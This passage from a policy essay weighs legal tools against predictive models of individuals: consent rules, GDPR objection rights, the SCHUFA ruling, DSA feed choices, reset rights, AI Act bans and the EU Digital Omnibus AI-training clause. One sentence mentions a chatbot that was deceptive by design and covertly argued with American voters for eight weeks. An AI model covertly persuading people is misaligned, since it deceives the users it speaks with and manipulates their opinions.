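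As foreign examples, she cites French criminal law on images and deepfakes, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and Danish amendments that she describes as giving citizens ownership of their face, voice and body. These laws protect a person's likeness, so they would not restrict a company that only predicts clicks. The Tennessee law also differs from her plan in how it treats the dead. It passes the rights in a person's name, voice and likeness to their heirs. Under a general exemption for the deceased, a company could make a twin of Elena after her death without asking anyone.

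Her list of exemptions omits fraud detection. The list is only illustrative, but the drafters would have to add this exemption, since people who commit fraud are unlikely to consent to a model that predicts it.

For consent, the briefing uses the standard for sensitive data in Article 9 of the UK GDPR, and quotes the law's general definition of consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A survey company that asks Elena for a two-hour interview can meet that standard, because she knows who is asking and what they intend to build, and she loses only the fee if she says no.

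Consent is much harder to get for an ordinary feed. Elena can't be well informed about what the software will learn from her viewing, because its makers don't know. A single embedding also serves many purposes, so she must either agree to all of them at once or answer a long series of questions. She may also not feel free to refuse. From late 2023 Meta asked Europeans to accept personalized advertising or pay for a subscription, and in 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million for failing to offer a real choice.

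People also stop reading requests that they see every day, as they have with cookie banners. The EU is trying to reduce the number of banners. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the member states want users to be able to refuse with one click, and websites to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. But the member states rejected the Commission's plan for browsers to send each user's choice automatically. Berjon, a technology policy expert, calls those signals one of the few real simplifications in the EU package in a critique titled *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*. Without such signals, a general consent rule for predictive models would mean another pop-up on every service Elena uses. Consent works much better when making the model is a separate event that she would notice anyway.

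The bill is unlikely to become law. It was introduced under the ten-minute rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a bill, and most such bills go no further. Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, reports that this one probably won't pass without the government's support. Ministers could still take up parts of it, since they asked for evidence on data regulation and AI in 2026. The submissions include Privacy International's *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2026).

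### The right to object and automated decisions

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to profiling. A company may start profiling Elena without asking, and she can then tell it to stop. Outside direct marketing, the outcome depends on her reasons and the company's. She might object because she is recovering from an eating disorder and her feed is full of diet videos. A bank looking for stolen cards can usually show compelling grounds to continue, but a platform that profiles her only to keep her watching longer would have a weak case.

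The right applies only if the company relies on its legitimate interests or on a public task. If a platform says it has to personalize Elena's feed to deliver the service she signed up for, its legal basis is the contract, and she would first have to show that this is wrong. She also has to know that the model exists, which is easy with YouTube but nearly impossible with a firm that builds twins from public posts.

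Article 22 also restricts the fully automated decisions that companies have to explain. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the person explicitly agrees. When the company relies on a contract or on agreement, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had turned down someone in Germany after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. Credit agencies used to argue that Article 22 didn't concern them because they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The Court rejected that argument because it would have left a gap in the applicant's protection. SCHUFA would deny having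 decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made.

The reasoning should extend to a firm that sells twins to employers. If employers almost always reject candidates whose twins predict that they would leave within a year, the firm arguably makes a decision about Elena when her twin generates that prediction. Elena would struggle to prove this because she knows about only one rejection, but a regulator could compare many. If an employer turned down 98 of 100 candidates with a bad prediction and 20 of 100 with a good one, it would be hard to deny that the predictions determined the outcomes. If the figures were 60 and 50, the employer could say that it had weighed other things.

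The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would have made it easier to justify automated decisions about contracts, by stating that a company may use software even where a human could decide. The member states' first draft kept Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most significant automated decisions if the organization tells people about them and offers human review. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data.

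California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. A business must give notice beforehand, explain the system on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception lets a business offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The rules explicitly exclude advertising, so in Los Angeles, Elena would have rights under them over a twin that helped an employer reject her, but not over the vector behind her ads. For the ads, she would have to rely on California's separate right to stop companies from selling or sharing her data.

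### Feeds without profiling, and the right to reset

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a simpler way to refuse. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Without giving a reason, Elena can choose a feed that shows the newest posts from accounts she follows, or one that shows what is popular in her country.

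This right covers the feed but not the model. Facebook could still calculate her embedding and use it for advertisements, as long as it didn't use it in that feed. The choice also helps people only if they can find the setting and it stays on. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feed easy to find and to stop its apps from switching people back.

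In July 2025, the Commons science committee called for a right to reset the algorithm, for people who like personalized feeds but dislike what theirs has become. Onwurah says in her press release that this right has not been provided, which is one reason for her bill.

To last, a reset would have to clear the vector and also make the software ignore all of Elena's earlier history. If a recommender gives equal weight to her last 3,000 videos, all of them about judo, and she switches to ten cooking videos a day, it will take 150 days for half of that history to be about cooking, whereas after a reset her first cooking video would be the only history the system used. Real systems give recent videos more weight, so the change would come sooner, but old viewing habits can still affect a feed for a long time.

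A reset doesn't protect people who object to being predicted, because a handful of clicks is enough to make them fairly predictable again. It does help people whose interests have changed, or who want to stop seeing videos about depression after a winter of watching them. Unlike deleting an account, it lets them keep their photos, subscriptions and friends. TikTok and Instagram already have reset buttons, so a legal right would mainly ensure that other platforms offered them and that resets also cleared the data used for advertising.

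### Limits on use

Consent and refusal require Elena to do something. A ban on a particular use protects her even if she never opens a settings page.

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a choice she would not otherwise have made. The choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A second ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that distort behavior by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

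The ban may well apply to a casino app that predicts when a customer is short of money and sends a bonus that night, because debt is an economic situation and gambling losses can be a significant harm. If the app instead picks people who are lonely after a breakup, it is doubtful whether loneliness counts as a "social situation", and a regulator would have to prove that the message was manipulative or deceptive. An agency that uses a detailed model of Elena to sell her a judo membership does not risk breaking the ban, however well the model works, because the membership doesn't hurt her.

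The threshold would also exclude most covert persuasion, since a ban that depends on proven harm suits extreme cases rather than everyday steering. The chatbot that secretly argued with American voters for eight weeks was deceptive by design, but it moved opinion by only about one point, which is hard to describe as significant harm to any one user. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes lawmakers' 2026 changes to other parts of the act as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Lawmakers also addressed one harmful use of a person's likeness by adding a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* dates this ban to December 2, 2026.

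The rules on targeted advertising are easier to apply because nobody has to prove harm. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as political opinions, health or sexual orientation, even if they explicitly consent. It also forbids advertisements based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The EU has had stricter rules for political advertisements since October 2025. Anyone who targets them online needs explicit consent and has to use data collected from the person concerned.

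The ban on sensitive targeting applies when an advertiser picks the label "interested in Green politicians". It is less clear whether it applies when an advertiser specifies no audience and the platform's software finds the people most likely to click. If an embedding encodes users' politics, the software may deliver a campaign almost entirely to people on the left, even though nobody chose a political label. Whether that is profiling "using" political data depends on whether an unlabeled direction in a vector counts as political data, which is unsettled. The ban covers only platforms, so an agency that emails Elena directly has to comply with the GDPR but not with this rule.

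In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the American scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog go further and propose a duty of loyalty. A company that people trust with their data should not process it, or design its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Doctors and lawyers already have comparable duties. An assistant bound by this duty could use its notes on Elena's finances to warn her about an overdraft, but not to find out how high a fee she would tolerate. The duty would cover new methods of exploitation without lawmakers having to list them.

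In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection to the related idea of "information fiduciaries". A company's directors already have duties to its shareholders, and a platform funded by advertising earns more when users watch for longer. A duty of loyalty to users would either be too weak to affect the business or require it to give up its main source of income. The objection is stronger for social media than for an assistant that Elena pays for, whose maker doesn't need to work against her to make money. The proposal also fails to cover a firm that builds a twin from her public posts, because the duty depends on a relationship of trust and the firm has never dealt with her.

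Limits on using a predictive model are often better than limits on making one. For example, a bank customer has little reason to object to a fraud score that flags unusual payments, but would have good reason to object if the bank used the same score to set their interest rate or sold it to a landlord. The GDPR already restricts using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but a specific ban on these uses would be simpler to enforce.

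### Limits on what a model may learn

A few rules in the AI Act prevent companies from misusing inferences about people by banning the inferences themselves. The act prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's politics, religion or sexual orientation, and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, systems that infer employees' emotions at work. It also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. These bans depend heavily on the method used. A company may not infer someone's politics from their face, but the act doesn't forbid inferring them from the accounts the person follows, which are probably a much better guide.

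A broader limit could require recommenders to leave political opinions out of their embeddings. In the simulation with X's suggestions, removing the left-right direction changed whom the system recommended but hardly changed the topics. An outside auditor could test compliance by recruiting 1,000 volunteers, half on the left and half on the right, and trying to identify each person's side from their vector. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, give or take about three points. If the auditor scores 85 percent before the removal and 52 percent afterward, the method is no longer clearly better than guessing. A more elaborate method might still detect political opinions, so the auditor should try several.

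Such a test is more informative than most tests of deletion because it covers thousands of people rather than one missing record. But if the ranking software also reads Elena's raw history, it can infer her politics again from there, so the auditor would have to check the final recommendations as well.

Excluding a topic from a model can also make the model less useful to the person it describes. An assistant that can't record health information can't keep a record of Elena's allergy, so Claude's approach of leaving out such topics unless the user switches them on seems better than a flat ban. Fraud models raise a different problem, because a bank that never records anyone's nationality may still infer it from regular transfers to family abroad, and those transfers may help predict fraud. Regulators would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

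### The EU's clause on AI training

The member states' October 2026 Council position on the Digital Omnibus would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR. The article would let companies process personal data to develop or operate AI systems on the basis of their legitimate interests, without asking for consent.

This rule would cover much more than training chatbots, the case people usually discuss. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes software that infers how to produce predictions or recommendations. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May 2026, ties the wording on AI to that definition. If the final text does the same, YouTube's recommender and a digital twin would both count as AI systems.

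A company that relies on legitimate interests today must pass three tests. Its interest must be lawful, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the person's own interests must not outweigh the company's. The new article would largely settle the first test in favor of AI. According to Cornelißen, companies would still have to weigh the interests, because this test is part of the legal basis that the article refers to.

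The privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, reads the text very differently. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that processing in the context of AI would automatically be lawful under the clause, and that companies' profits would typically override people's rights. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". The clause would apply to data that people typed into social networks decades ago, and to people who have never been customers of an AI company.

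"Automatically" looks too strong if the weighing of interests survives, but the article could easily work as a presumption. A regulator that wants to stop a company would have to argue against a provision that lawmakers wrote for exactly this kind of use. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* raises the same concern about the Commission's proposal. *The EU digital omnibuses AI and the Amish*, from Linklaters, a law firm that isn't campaigning on the issue, also describes legitimate interests as applying presumptively under that proposal.

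The Commission had proposed a right to object that companies could not override, as the industry group EAIF (2026) notes in its comments. The Council refers instead to the existing Article 21, which lets companies override an objection on compelling grounds. noyb points out that Article 21 would apply even if the new text didn't mention it, which is true of processing based on legitimate interests. But Cornelißen reports that the Council would apply the right to AI processing on any legal basis. If so, Elena would gain a right to object when a platform relies on its contract with her. She should object before the company trains shared parameters on her data, because an objection can do little to undo the effects of that training.

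The plan limits learning from sensitive data. As Cornelißen describes it, such data may be present only incidentally, and a company must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The May draft added that the exception doesn't cover sensitive data that people enter in prompts or that the company needs for its purpose.

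This could matter a great deal for recommender systems, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti consider unlawful because they learn users' politics. A platform could reply that the politics in its embeddings are incidental. But once somebody showed it the direction in the embeddings that represents left-right politics, it would have to remove that direction or stop it from affecting recommendations. Platforms therefore have a reason not to look for such directions, so much would depend on how strictly regulators enforced the draft's requirement for precautions throughout the system's life.

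#### The case for the change

Supporters say the clause mostly confirms what companies already do. AI developers often rely on legitimate interests today, but they can't be sure that every national regulator will accept it. A single rule would give them certainty instead of 27 different answers. White quotes Irish ministers who expect the package as a whole to reduce compliance costs and make it easier to do business across Europe. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* mentions estimates that the GDPR has cut smaller firms' profits by around 8.5 percent on average. That figure covers the entire law, so it is weak evidence of what this article would save.

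The best argument for the clause is that a developer that trains a language model on text from the web can't contact everyone the text mentions, so a strict consent rule would amount to a ban. But this doesn't justify the clause for most predictive models of individuals. YouTube, for example, can ask Elena for consent the next time she opens the app. Lawmakers could allow training on web text without consent and still require more from a company that models its own account holders.

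Berjon doubts that the clause would help European challengers. Small firms would face new legal uncertainty that large firms have the lawyers to handle, and the main beneficiaries would be the mostly foreign companies that already hold huge amounts of data. noyb makes a similar point. Both oppose the change, but the argument is plausible because permission to use existing data is worth most to the companies that have the most of it.

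#### A position that may still change

The Council reversed its position on the AI clause in 2026, which suggests that the matter is unsettled. Its April draft rejected the clause, a position Agence Europe (2026) described as stricter than that of the EU's data protection authorities, who had favored the clause with safeguards. In May the idea returned in the draft's explanatory recitals, and by September it was an article again. Latvia objected in the spring that rules for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality (Council of the EU, 2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Bulgaria and Estonia shared this view in October, while Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify any use of real data.

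Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position for different reasons. Germany had pushed for looser rules. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), it even wanted to restrict people's rights to get information and corrections from AI companies.

The European Parliament has not yet taken a position, and its two lead negotiators disagree. Ströbele Romero quotes the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand as saying that she accepts no compromises on data protection. The conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. The two have more than 1,500 amendments to work through before the vote planned for February 2027.

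### Four models under the four kinds of rule

The table combines existing law with the proposals above. It assumes that Elena lives in the EU, that a company she has never dealt with built the twin from her public posts, and that the fraud score belongs to her bank.

| Rule | Advertising embedding | Assistant's memory | Twin made by a third party | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before making it | Weak. It would probably become another banner, and Onwurah's written definition may not apply | Workable. The company can ask when Elena first switches memory on | Strong. She can refuse without losing a service | Unworkable. Fraudsters would refuse |
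| Refusal or reset | Strong against marketing, where she needs no reason. A reset lasts only until she has clicked on a few new things | Strong if one control switches memory off and clears both the notes and what they came from | Weak until she learns that the twin exists. *SCHUFA* helps if an employer relies heavily on its answers | Refusal usually fails. She may get human review if the score blocks her account |
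| Limits on use | Platforms can't target with sensitive data, but automatic delivery may get around this. The manipulation ban requires significant harm | A duty of loyalty fits well, because she confides in the assistant | A ban on using it for hiring or lending would help most. Loyalty doesn't fit, as she has no relationship with the maker | The most useful rule. The bank could detect fraud but not set her interest rate or sell the score |
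| Limits on learning | Promising. Engineers can remove political information and auditors can test for it | Useful as a default that she can change, since she may want it to remember an allergy | Difficult. A general language model can infer sensitive facts from harmless posts | Possible for traits such as religion, but payment patterns may reveal them anyway |
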